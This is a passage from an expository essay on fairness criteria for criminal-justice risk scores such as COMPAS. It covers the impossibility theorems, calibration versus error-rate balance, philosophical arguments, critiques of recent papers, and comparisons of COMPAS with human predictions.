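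### How much of the gap is unavoidable?

The identity does not fix the size of the gap. If predictive values and false negative rates are equal, the false positive rates must differ by the ratio of the two groups' odds, which is 1.059/0.649, or 1.63. The actual ratio in Broward was 1.91. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants pulled it down by a factor of 0.85, and their lower false negative rate pushed it up by a factor of 1.38. Different base rates therefore explain much of ProPublica's finding but not its exact size. (Correcting ProPublica's cutoff mistake raises the ratio of the odds to 1.73.)

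A county can choose where the gap appears, and Chouldechova describes three options. It could equalise both predictive values and false positive rates, but only by missing many more of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, which would raise their false negative rate from 28 percent to around 70 percent. It could instead equalise false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates, as in the example above. Or it could equalise both error rates and accept unequal predictive values. If both error rates were 35 percent for everyone, 66 percent of flagged Black defendants would go on to have a new arrest, compared with 55 percent of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this third option may be the best in at least some cases, and notes that a county could achieve it by using a different threshold for each group.

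Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, show the same conflict by starting with equal error rates. They imagine 1,000 women on parole, half of whom fail, and a prediction whose false positive and false negative rates are both 40 percent. Of the women predicted to fail, 40 percent succeed. For men, they double the number who fail and change nothing else. Both error rates stay at 40 percent, but only 25 percent of the men predicted to fail succeed, and 57 percent of the predictions of success are wrong, compared with 40 percent for women. When they retune the prediction for men so that a prediction of success is as reliable as it is for women, the men's false negative rate falls to 20 percent, half the women's.

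These differences matter most when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy in which flagged defendants get the longest sentence that the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not be arrested again, the difference in average sentence between the groups is the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants among those with no new arrest. Among people with a new arrest, the gap would be nearly as large, because a larger share of the white defendants go unflagged.

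The gap shrinks but does not disappear among people with similar records. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were 1.72 times as high.

### The same conflict without a threshold

A natural suspicion is that the trouble comes from cutting a fine-grained score into "flagged" and "not flagged". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ruled this out. They studied scores that estimate a probability, and asked when such a score can meet three conditions:

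- Calibration within groups: among the members of a group who receive a score of v, a share v have the outcome. Of the people in each group who score 0.3, for example, 30 percent have it.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

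The two balance conditions extend equal false negative and false positive rates to scores that can take many values. The calibration condition is stricter than the usual one because it also requires the score to equal the true probability. COMPAS deciles do not meet this condition, but an analyst could replace each decile with the share of people in it who had a new arrest, and the theorem would apply to the resulting scores.

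The extra requirement matters because the balance conditions compare average scores. If the ten labels were arbitrary, someone could choose ten numbers that made the averages match without moving any defendant to another category, although the numbers might no longer rise with risk.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. By calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome, so the group's average score is p. That average is also a mixture of x and y:

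p = (1 − p)x + py

Rearranging gives:

p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

In each group, the total amount by which people with the outcome score below 1 equals the total amount by which people without it score above 0. The balance conditions require x and y, the average scores of people without and with the outcome, to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, this equality gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. If the base rates differ, y must therefore be 1, which makes x equal to 0. The score is then a perfect prediction, with 1 for everyone who will have the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

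The invented table in the first section illustrates the equation. Its calibrated scores are 0.6 for flagged people and 0.2 for everyone else. In group A, people without the outcome score 0.33 on average and people with it score 0.50. In group B, which has a lower base rate, the averages are 0.26 and 0.40. So among people who will not have the outcome, members of group A score higher on average than members of group B, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

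Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) graph the proof in *On Fairness and Calibration*, with x on one axis and 1 − y on the other. A perfect score sits at the origin. Calibration confines each group to a straight line through the origin with a slope of (1 − p)/p. In Broward the slopes are 0.94 for Black defendants and 1.54 for white defendants. Lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, so a calibrated score can give the two groups equal values on both axes only if it is perfect.

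One possible compromise is to keep calibration and equalise just one kind of error. Pleiss and colleagues show that this is sometimes possible, but only by making the score worse for the group it serves better. Their method picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The resulting scores are calibrated and have one error rate that is equal across the groups. They prove that no calibrated alternative would make fewer errors if the other group's score cannot be improved. They still find the method hard to defend because the court would ignore information about people chosen at random.

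On COMPAS, even this compromise failed to equalise the average scores of Black and white defendants with no new arrest. If each defendant's score is the arrest rate among people of the same race and flag status, the published counts give an average of 0.48 for Black defendants with no new arrest and 0.36 for white defendants. Discarding all information about white defendants would raise their average only to their base rate of 0.39, still well below 0.48.

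### Exceptions and near misses

A score can meet all three conditions in two situations: perfect prediction and equal base rates. No one has come close to perfect prediction for new arrests. When base rates are equal, a developer can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the shared base rate as a score, but that score is useless. Better scores may also meet them, though equal base rates don't guarantee it. If 40 percent of each group will have the outcome, a score could predict perfectly for one group and give everyone in the other 0.4. It would be calibrated for both groups, but people who go on to have the outcome would average 1 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

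The yes-or-no version has a slightly wider exception, in which an imperfect score can satisfy both predictive parity and error rate balance if it never raises a false alarm. PPV is then 1 and FPR is 0 for both groups, whatever their base rates, and the score can miss the same share of reoffenders in each group. COMPAS flags are wrong far too often for this exception to apply.

A county might accept small differences instead of exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. They don't specify how near, but Matsui Smola and Smola derive a usable equation. For a calibrated score, a weighted average of the two balance gaps equals the base-rate gap multiplied by x + (1 − y), where x and y come from either one of the groups. Suppose a county with a base-rate gap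 of 12 points wants neither balance gap to exceed 2 points. Then x + (1 − y) can be at most 2/12, or about 0.17. For COMPAS, using the same two-value score as before, it is 0.92 for Black defendants and 0.91 for white defendants, so a score would have to be far more accurate than COMPAS to keep both gaps within 2 points.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) is more optimistic. It argues that practitioners rarely need exact equality and might accept a difference in false positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. The paper finds that when small differences are allowed on each measure, many possible models have similar false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. Experiments on five real datasets support this, and flagging fewer people often made such models easier to find.

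This does not contradict the approximate theorem, because Bell and colleagues compare predictive values at one threshold, a much weaker requirement than calibration at every score, and allow wider tolerances. If a flag in Broward were right 63.5 percent of the time for Black defendants and 58.5 percent for white defendants, with false negative rates of 60 and 55 percent, then by Chouldechova's identity the false positive rates would be 24 and 21 percent. No gap would exceed 5 points, but the score would miss most future arrests in both groups. The identity permits these numbers but does not show that anyone could build a score that achieves them.

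A tolerance set in percentage points can also allow large relative differences when the rates are low, as they were when ProPublica counted only the high COMPAS band as a flag.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, offer another way around the theorem. They require calibration from the score but equal error rates only from the yes-or-no classification that a threshold produces. Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will have the outcome, and 20 of 100 in group B. A calibrated score rates 50 members of group A at 80 percent and the other 50 at 20 percent. It rates 32 members of group B at 50 percent and the other 68 at about 6 percent. If everyone above 40 percent is flagged, the false positive and false negative rates are both 20 percent in each group. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so the flag cannot be equally predictive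 in both groups. A flagged person has an 80 percent chance of the outcome in group A but only a 50 percent chance in group B. A judge could see this difference from the full score but not from the flag alone.

### Base rates and human judges

None of these proofs depends on why the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about where the labels come from. In Broward the labels are arrests, and the theorem would still apply if label bias had inflated the recorded base rate for Black defendants. Someone can therefore accept the mathematics and still think that the unequal error rates result from an injustice. The mathematics does rule out the claim that unequal error rates must come from a defect in the formula.

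Getting rid of the software would not free a county from this conflict. A judge who detains some defendants and releases others also sorts people into two categories, and the same four counts would describe the judge's predictions if we could observe what every defendant would have done after release. Kleinberg and colleagues say their result applies equally to human decision-makers. Judges and scores may still make errors of different sizes, and the theorems allow a judge's decisions to have both unequal predictive values and unequal error rates.

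### A fixed total to divide

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the question of whether a score can be fair in every sense with an equation for how far it must fall short. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that:

net miscalibration between groups + net imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

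Miscalibration here is the difference in outcomes between members of the two groups who have the same score, and imbalance is the difference in scores between members who have the same outcome. Both are averages that give more weight to scores or outcomes that many people in both groups have. The mean squared error measures how inaccurate the score is. The last term is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it, and it is zero when base rates are equal.

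Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". It is zero only if the score is perfect or the base rates are equal, which implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. In all other cases, if a developer reduces one kind of disparity without changing the score's accuracy, another kind must grow by the same weighted amount.

They also give a version for simple flags, so the budget for Broward can be calculated from the published counts. The mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants were 66 percent of the people with a new arrest and 55 percent of those without one, a difference of 0.116. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a budget of 0.0263. Differences in predictive value, for flagged and unflagged people together, account for 0.0116 of it, and differences in error rates account for the other 0.0147. Correcting the cutoff mistake raises the total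 to about 0.028 and splits it almost evenly between the two.

Measured this way, COMPAS departs from Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's by similar amounts. This is less flattering to COMPAS than the usual summary, in which the score meets the first standard and fails the second. The two departures are in opposite directions. The ratings slightly understated Black defendants' risk of arrest relative to white defendants', but the error rates were less favourable to Black defendants. If Northpointe had removed the differences in predictive value without making the score more accurate, the error-rate part would have grown from 0.0147 to the full 0.0263.

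The equation implies that accuracy and fairness need not conflict, since a more accurate score has less total disparity. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on COMPAS and three other datasets, models with more input features were more accurate and had less total disparity. Standard methods for making a model fairer tended to reduce one disparity, increase another and make the model somewhat less accurate, which increased the total. The total can mislead, however, because its terms can be positive or negative and cancel out. A score that is too harsh on a group in one respect and too lenient in another could have a net disparity near zero and still treat many people badly.

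The result also changes when the outcome is an amount, such as a patient's medical spending. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone in the lower half scores 0.25 while everyone in the upper half scores 0.75. One group makes up 10 percent of the people in the lower half and 90 percent of those in the upper half, so its average outcome is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for everyone else. People with the same score still have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome have the same score, so there is no conflict even though the score is imperfect and the groups differ. The example depends on group membership being unrelated to the outcome within each half, which seems unlikely in real spending data. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the conflict returns if the group's share rises or falls steadily with the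 outcome and the score does not exaggerate differences in the outcome.

### No finite checklist is enough

The other 2026 extension concerns the lists of fairness tests that some people write in response to these conflicts. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of tests the groups pass, there is another test they would fail. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan, "Gotta catch 'em all."

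A test here compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of people flagged. Two groups could have the same average age and the same average number of prior offences but still differ in how many members are both young and often arrested. Adding a test for that combination would leave other differences. The proof represents the whole difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each test as a direction in that space. The groups pass a test when the arrow is perpendicular to that test's direction. A finite number of directions cannot span the space, so the arrow can be perpendicular to all of them and still have nonzero length, which means the groups still differ. The groups would then fail a test in the arrow's own direction.

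Unlike the older theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal. It also shows less about fairness than its title suggests, because it counts every difference between the groups' data as a potential failure, even a difference in average age, which few people would call unfair in itself. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a remaining difference matters depends on the decision.

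They connect their theorem to the earlier ones by considering infinite lists that leave nothing out. A complete list can guarantee any one of three properties: scores have the same distribution in both groups, scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, or a given score implies the same chance of the outcome in both groups. When base rates differ between the groups, no score can satisfy any two of these properties unless it is perfect or carries no information about the outcome, and for some pairs even these exceptions don't apply.

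For COMPAS, the practical problem is smaller than the theorem might suggest. In one analysis of 5,278 defendants, with a base-rate gap of 13.2 points, the two most useful tests left only about 10 percent of the measured difference between Black and white defendants, on a squared scale. Reaching the same level took 12 tests on an income dataset and 30 on a larger dataset from California. However, these tests are abstract combinations of the input features, not quantities a court would recognise, such as false positive rates.

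They also measured how much predictive performance a county would lose if it gave up predictive parity to equalize error rates. They trained their own model on the COMPAS data and judged each decision rule by its true positive rate (1 − FNR) minus its false positive rate, which is 0 for a useless rule and 1 for a perfect one. The best rule for each group separately reached 0.37 in one group and 0.31 in the other. The best rule with identical error rates reached 0.31 in both, so performance fell only for the group whose arrests were easier to predict. Applying this rule requires knowing each defendant's race, because it sets separate thresholds for Black and white defendants.

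## Which kind of fairness should a risk score satisfy?

A county can equalise error rates by setting separate thresholds for Black and white defendants. It will then jail some people and release others of a different race who have the same predicted risk. The theorems can't show whether this is fairer than a single threshold, because that depends on what a county owes the people it scores.

### The case for one threshold

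Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, start from two things a county wants when it decides whom to detain before trial. It wants to prevent violent crime, and it wants to jail as few people as possible. They put both on one scale by letting c, a number between 0 and 1, stand for the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If c is 0.25, detaining four people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime. The measure of a policy is then:

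utility = violent crimes prevented − c × number of people detained

Detaining someone with a risk of p prevents p crimes on average and does harm equivalent to c crimes, so the net benefit is p − c. The best policy is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is above c and release everyone else, whatever their race.

Suppose the county also insists on equal detention rates across races. Its best option is to rank the defendants of each race by risk and detain the same share from the top of each list. If the races have different distributions of risk, the risk threshold for detention will differ by race.

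If false positive rates must be equal across races, the best policy still uses a risk cutoff within each group, though the cutoffs will almost always differ by race. Suppose a policy detains ten people with a 20 percent risk and releases 20 members of the same group with a 60 percent risk. Each set includes eight people who would not commit a violent crime, so the county could detain the 20 instead of the ten without changing the group's false positive rate. It would detain ten more people but prevent 12 violent crimes instead of two. This is a gain because c, the harm of detaining one person relative to the harm of one violent crime, is less than 1. Any policy that passes over riskier members of a group can be improved in this way.

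Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the downside of these constraints from ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. The outcome was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own model on every available feature except race, partly because nobody had fitted COMPAS to Broward. Their model ranked defendants by risk slightly better than COMPAS did (AUC 0.75 against 0.73). Every policy detained 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk for violence.

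| Constraint | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Out of 1,000 defendants, the county would detain 300. Equalising false positive rates means lowering the threshold for white defendants and raising it for Black defendants. The 300 would then include 42 white defendants who fall below the common threshold, in place of 42 Black defendants above it. The paper calls these white defendants "low risk", though some may fall only just below that threshold.

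These estimates probably have the same cutoff mistake as ProPublica's file, judging by the paper's description of its sample. Its effect on the percentages in the table is hard to guess.

The single threshold, however, would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

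The theorem also depends on what counts as utility. The formula treats every detention as equally harmful and leaves out long-term effects, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without children. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness build in the decision-maker's interests, and would rather study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare within and across groups. If a county thought each further detention did more damage in neighbourhoods that had already lost many people to jail, it would want a higher c there, and the same mathematics would then produce more than one threshold.

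### Why error rates can differ under an even-handed rule

False positive rates can differ even if base rates are equal and the county knows everyone's risk exactly. Suppose it detains everyone above 50 percent:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a 60% risk | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 60 people with a 10% risk | 80 people with a 22.5% risk |
| People who would reoffend | 24 + 6 = 30 | 12 + 18 = 30 |
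| Detained | 40 | 20 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 16 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 16/70 = 23% | 8/70 = 11% |

The county treats people with the same risk alike, and detained people are equally likely to reoffend in either group. The false positive rate is still twice as high in group A, because more of its members are well above the threshold.

The county could equalise the false positive rates by releasing 20 of the 40 high-risk people in group A, of whom 12 would reoffend. Or it could detain about ten people from group B whose risk is only 22.5 percent. The rates would also match if police arrested another 70 members of group A who posed no risk and the county released them the same day. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 16/140, or 11 percent, but no one already in jail would be better off, and 70 people would have been arrested needlessly.

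Economists call this infra-marginality. To find out whether an official holds two groups to different standards, one has to look at the people who only just crossed the line. A false positive rate also includes people far from the line, so it depends on the make-up of the group as well as the standard. This is a strong objection to treating ProPublica's figures as proof of bias. Black defendants in Broward more often had high predicted risks, partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests.

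### The claim of people who will not reoffend

The objection will not satisfy a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. If all we know about such a defendant in Broward is their race, their chance of being jailed by mistake under the single threshold is 32 percent if they are Black and 14 percent if they are white.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives this complaint a theoretical basis by separating belief from action. Predictive value helps an official decide what to believe about a person with a given score, but what the official should do also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A doctor may treat a baby for rabies after a bat gets into the house, although the baby is very unlikely to have been bitten, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a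 criminal one. Fair treatment is mostly about action, so Hellman thinks predictive parity is the wrong measure of it.

Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across racial groups. Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer is a judgement about how to weigh the two errors, and that weighing should not vary by race. Calculated from ProPublica's published counts, the ratio for COMPAS is 45/28, or 1.6, for Black defendants and 23/48, or 0.5, for white defendants. On their face, these ratios suggest that the county is far more willing to jail a harmless Black defendant than a harmless white one.

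But Hellman concedes that the appearance is misleading. Blackstone's ratio applies to people with a given amount of evidence against them, whereas error rates cover everyone in the pool. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, we would hope for a very different ratio, even if the courts applied the same standard. The rule in the example above weighs errors identically, yet the ratio is 1.1 for group A (23/20) and 0.2 for group B (11/60).

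Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as grounds for suspicion. It gives a county a reason to spend money checking whether its data are skewed, and it may also be a sign that the score compounds an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict accurately, but it makes them worse off because someone wronged them before. The same is true of a score that penalises people for leaving school early if their schools were bad.

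This second concern seems right, but error rates are a poor guide to it. A score could count childhood abuse equally against people of every race and still have balanced error rates. An abused person who reoffends can also object to having the abuse counted against them, just as one who doesn't reoffend can, though only the second is a false positive.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq would weigh a policy's total benefits and harms for the racial minority. Much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so releasing more high-risk Black defendants may harm other Black people. Hellman replies that the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people whom the algorithm scores. That comparison fits the defendant's complaint better, since a defendant jailed by mistake gains little from his neighbours being safer. But it leaves out the neighbours, whom a county can hardly ignore when it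 sets the threshold.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to settle the question with an example that is clearly fair. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Some of the coins are weighted. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

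Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains ten with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results are not:

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
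| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria proposed as requirements of fairness. He tests them on an imagined algorithm that predicts coin flips for people in two rooms, using only the known bias of each person's coin. The algorithm treats nobody differently because of their room, yet it violates ten of the criteria, including the error rate balance that ProPublica wanted and the predictive parity that Northpointe wanted. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. Calibration, the remaining criterion, could still be necessary, because if the same score implied different risks in different groups, using it would amount to treating people differently because of their group.

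Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group. Hedden accepts that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, in which case the remedy might be criminal justice reform or different thresholds for different groups. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong, and that calibration may not be enough for fairness.

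The random assignment is one weakness. Rooms of 20 people can differ greatly by luck, but rooms of thousands would almost certainly look alike. A large gap between thousands of Black and white defendants cannot be luck, so unlike the gap between the rooms, it needs an explanation. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, shapes people's lives and the features used to calculate a score.

Other replies dispute the analogy itself. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper written with three colleagues. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who resemble him. They argue that this makes the score a morally different kind of prediction, which may call for different fairness constraints. The difference is real, and it gives a defendant a reason to object to being judged by what others did. But white defendants could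 make the same objection, so it is less clear why it should require equal error rates between races.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that a fair score need not even be calibrated. In ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and it is hard to see why an algorithm should be different. Calibration can also conflict with keeping a score blind to group membership. In one of Hedden's coin examples, the coins are unlabeled, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30 percent chance. A calibrated score then has to take the room into account. In Broward County, women had fewer new arrests than men with the same COMPAS score, so a calibrated score would have to take sex into account. When the two conflict, Hedden would give up blindness before calibration.

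Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a compromise condition called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its useful properties. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with balanced error rates outside trivial cases. It may not be enough for a court, though, because a score that satisfies only Spanning may mean different things for different groups.

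Some complaints do not involve comparing groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry includes these alongside the comparative ones. For example, a defendant might object that a court should not jail anyone for a crime that a formula predicts. Equalising a statistic across groups would not address his objection.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves point out that calibration also has a serious weakness. If 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants will reoffend, an official who wants to release every white defendant could announce that he will detain anyone with a risk above 30 percent. He could then use prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignore that information for white defendants and score them all at 20 percent.

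These scores are calibrated, so 20 percent of the people who score 20 percent reoffend, whatever their race. But no white defendant can cross the threshold. If 40 of every 100 Black defendants score at the lowest level, 40 at the middle level and 20 at the highest, the county detains those 20, and 12 of them would not have reoffended.

Lenders who practised redlining did the reverse. They judged applicants by neighbourhood and ignored their individual finances, so creditworthy people from minorities who lived in poor areas could not get loans. Ignoring this information hurt minorities because it would have identified the good applicants among them, whereas the official helps a group by ignoring information that would identify its dangerous defendants.

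The official's trick produces a false positive rate of 12/80, or 15 percent, for Black defendants and zero for white defendants, although the base rates are equal. This gap is the kind of warning that Hellman has in mind. But an honest score could produce the same figures if white defendants really were all alike in risk. Scores and outcomes aren't enough to tell the two cases apart, so someone has to examine what information the developer had and how the developer used it.

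Carelessness can have the same effect as malice. Developers sometimes drop a feature because it predicts better for one race than for another, which may throw away useful information about the group it predicts well. Hellman would let them use race to decide which features to apply to which group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had ignored information on purpose, but their simple model slightly outperformed COMPAS, which suggests that COMPAS left some information unused. Sharad Goel, one of those colleagues, later wrote in an abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that calibration is generally desirable but "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

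A county that chooses a single threshold should therefore also ask for the most informative score it can get for every group. More accurate scores reduce both kinds of error. Hellman recommends them, as do Corbett-Davies and colleagues.

### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the idea that making risk scores fairer leads to more crime. They try to show first that race causes higher COMPAS scores, and then that correcting for this need not make predictions meaningfully worse.

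For the first part, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used 60,789 score records from ProPublica's Broward data and compared similar Black and non-Black people in three ways. Weighting gives some people more influence than others until the two groups have similar characteristics. If the Black group is younger, for instance, its young members count for less. Matching pairs each Black person with similar people from the other group and discards those with no good match. A causal forest, a machine-learning method, repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares the two groups within each set. The estimates range from 0.124 to 0.190, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret as scores 12 to 19 percent higher for Black people than for others with the same criminal history, socioeconomic status and location.

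The data do not support that reading. The paper's list of variables includes sex, year of birth, language, marital status, and legal and custody status, but no prior offences, employment or income. COMPAS relies heavily on criminal history, so two people who count as similar under these methods could have very different records. ProPublica's regression at least controlled for the number of prior offences. The same methods also produce an "effect" of −0.31 to −0.33 for being married, larger than the one for race. Marital status is not among the published inputs to the violent score, so a likelier explanation is that married people have shorter records and steadier jobs.

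The units are also unclear. The estimates look like differences in the chance of receiving a high score, which would make them percentage points, but at one point the paper incorrectly describes them as a gap in recidivism rates. Because the outcome is COMPAS's own score, the estimates cannot show whether the higher scores were mistaken.

The claim that algorithms amplify bias has a second problem. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the Broward file COMPAS's "training dataset", but it records people whom COMPAS had already scored in 2013 and 2014. Northpointe had built the score years earlier from other data, and they say elsewhere in the paper that COMPAS learned from arrests across the United States. They trained a new model on the file to imitate COMPAS's ratings. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the file, and 2.66 times as likely to be rated high risk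 by the new model.

A model that turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers can easily widen a gap between groups. If 60 percent of people with one set of characteristics have high scores and 40 percent of people with another set do, a model that picks the more likely category will label everyone in the first set "high" and everyone in the second "low." This hazard does not show that COMPAS made the bias in arrest data worse.

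To measure the cost of fairness, they adjusted their model until it flagged Black people and others at nearly the same rate, and checked the results against new arrests in a corrected version of ProPublica's two-year file. Their counts give the following:

| | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black people flagged | 218 of 621 (35%) | 14 of 621 (2%) |
| Others flagged | 82 of 623 (13%) | 9 of 623 (1%) |
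| Flagged, no new arrest | 90 | 3 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 231 of 441 | 421 of 441 |

The adjusted model treats the groups alike because it flags almost nobody. It therefore wrongly flags very few people, but it also misses 95 percent of those whom police arrested again. Releasing everyone would also treat the groups alike. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the number of detainees fixed.

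A second adjusted model, meant to equalise error rates, did better. The share of correct predictions fell only slightly, from 76.5 to 75.9 percent. But this model flagged about half as many people as the one it replaced, and it missed 261 new arrests instead of 151. Its error rates also remained unequal. Among people with no new arrest, it flagged 8 percent of Black people and 3 percent of others.

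The paper's best argument does not depend on any of these estimates. If arrest records have label bias, a model that becomes worse at predicting arrests may not become worse at predicting crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little, but they say it does not reduce safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in the arrest data.

That conditional argument is sound, but someone still has to measure the bias. Suppose that equal false positive rates required a risk threshold of 30 percent for Black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants. Courts could make this change without reducing public safety only if the ratio of arrest risk to the risk of committing a crime were at least 1.5 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The clearest disparities the paper cites are in drug arrests, but Corbett-Davies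 and colleagues estimated a 7 percent increase in violent crime, where they think policing distorts the record less.

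## Does COMPAS predict better than people or a simple rule?

Whichever standard of fairness a county chooses, it has little reason to buy a risk score that predicts no better than a person or a simple rule. In Broward County, both came close to COMPAS's accuracy, although people did much worse when researchers made their task more realistic.

### Untrained people

In 2018 Julia Dressel and the computer scientist Hany Farid published *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's file, giving each person's age, sex, current charge, adult convictions and juvenile charges, but not race. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

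In Dressel and Farid's experiment, COMPAS was slightly more accurate than the typical individual and about as accurate as a group of 20. Participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* by Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), who later repeated the experiment. Twenty people judged each defendant, and taking the majority view raised accuracy to 67 percent. Telling participants the defendant's race made almost no difference.

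Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a crude measure because it depends on the base rate. In these 1,000 cases, 48 percent of defendants had a new arrest, so predicting no new arrest for anybody would have been right 52 percent of the time. But the cases came from the file to which ProPublica had mistakenly added 998 recidivists. Among Black and white defendants in the corrected file, the same prediction is right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS is still right 65 percent of the time, so its lead shrinks from about 13 points to 3. An accuracy of 65 percent therefore means little without the base rate, though the smaller lead makes COMPAS look worse than it is, because the score still ranks people as well as before.

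### Feedback and base rates

Critics thought that Dressel and Farid had made the task too easy. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), pointed out that the descriptions contained almost nothing except known predictors of crime, whereas a judge has to pick these out of long and sometimes misleading reports. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom find out about their own decisions. The researchers paid participants a dollar, plus a five-dollar bonus for accuracy above 65 percent, which might have tempted some to look up the best predictors.

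Lin and colleagues tested some of these objections with 645 participants. They asked for probabilities instead of a yes or no, and chose at random who would get feedback. For the Broward cases, the share of correct predictions was:

| Outcome | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Violent arrest | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

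For arrests of any kind, the original result held up, even without feedback. For violent arrests, people without feedback predicted far too many, although the instructions repeatedly stated the base rate. Participants who saw the outcomes gradually learned to predict fewer. COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy for violent arrests was no better than that of predicting that nobody would have one.

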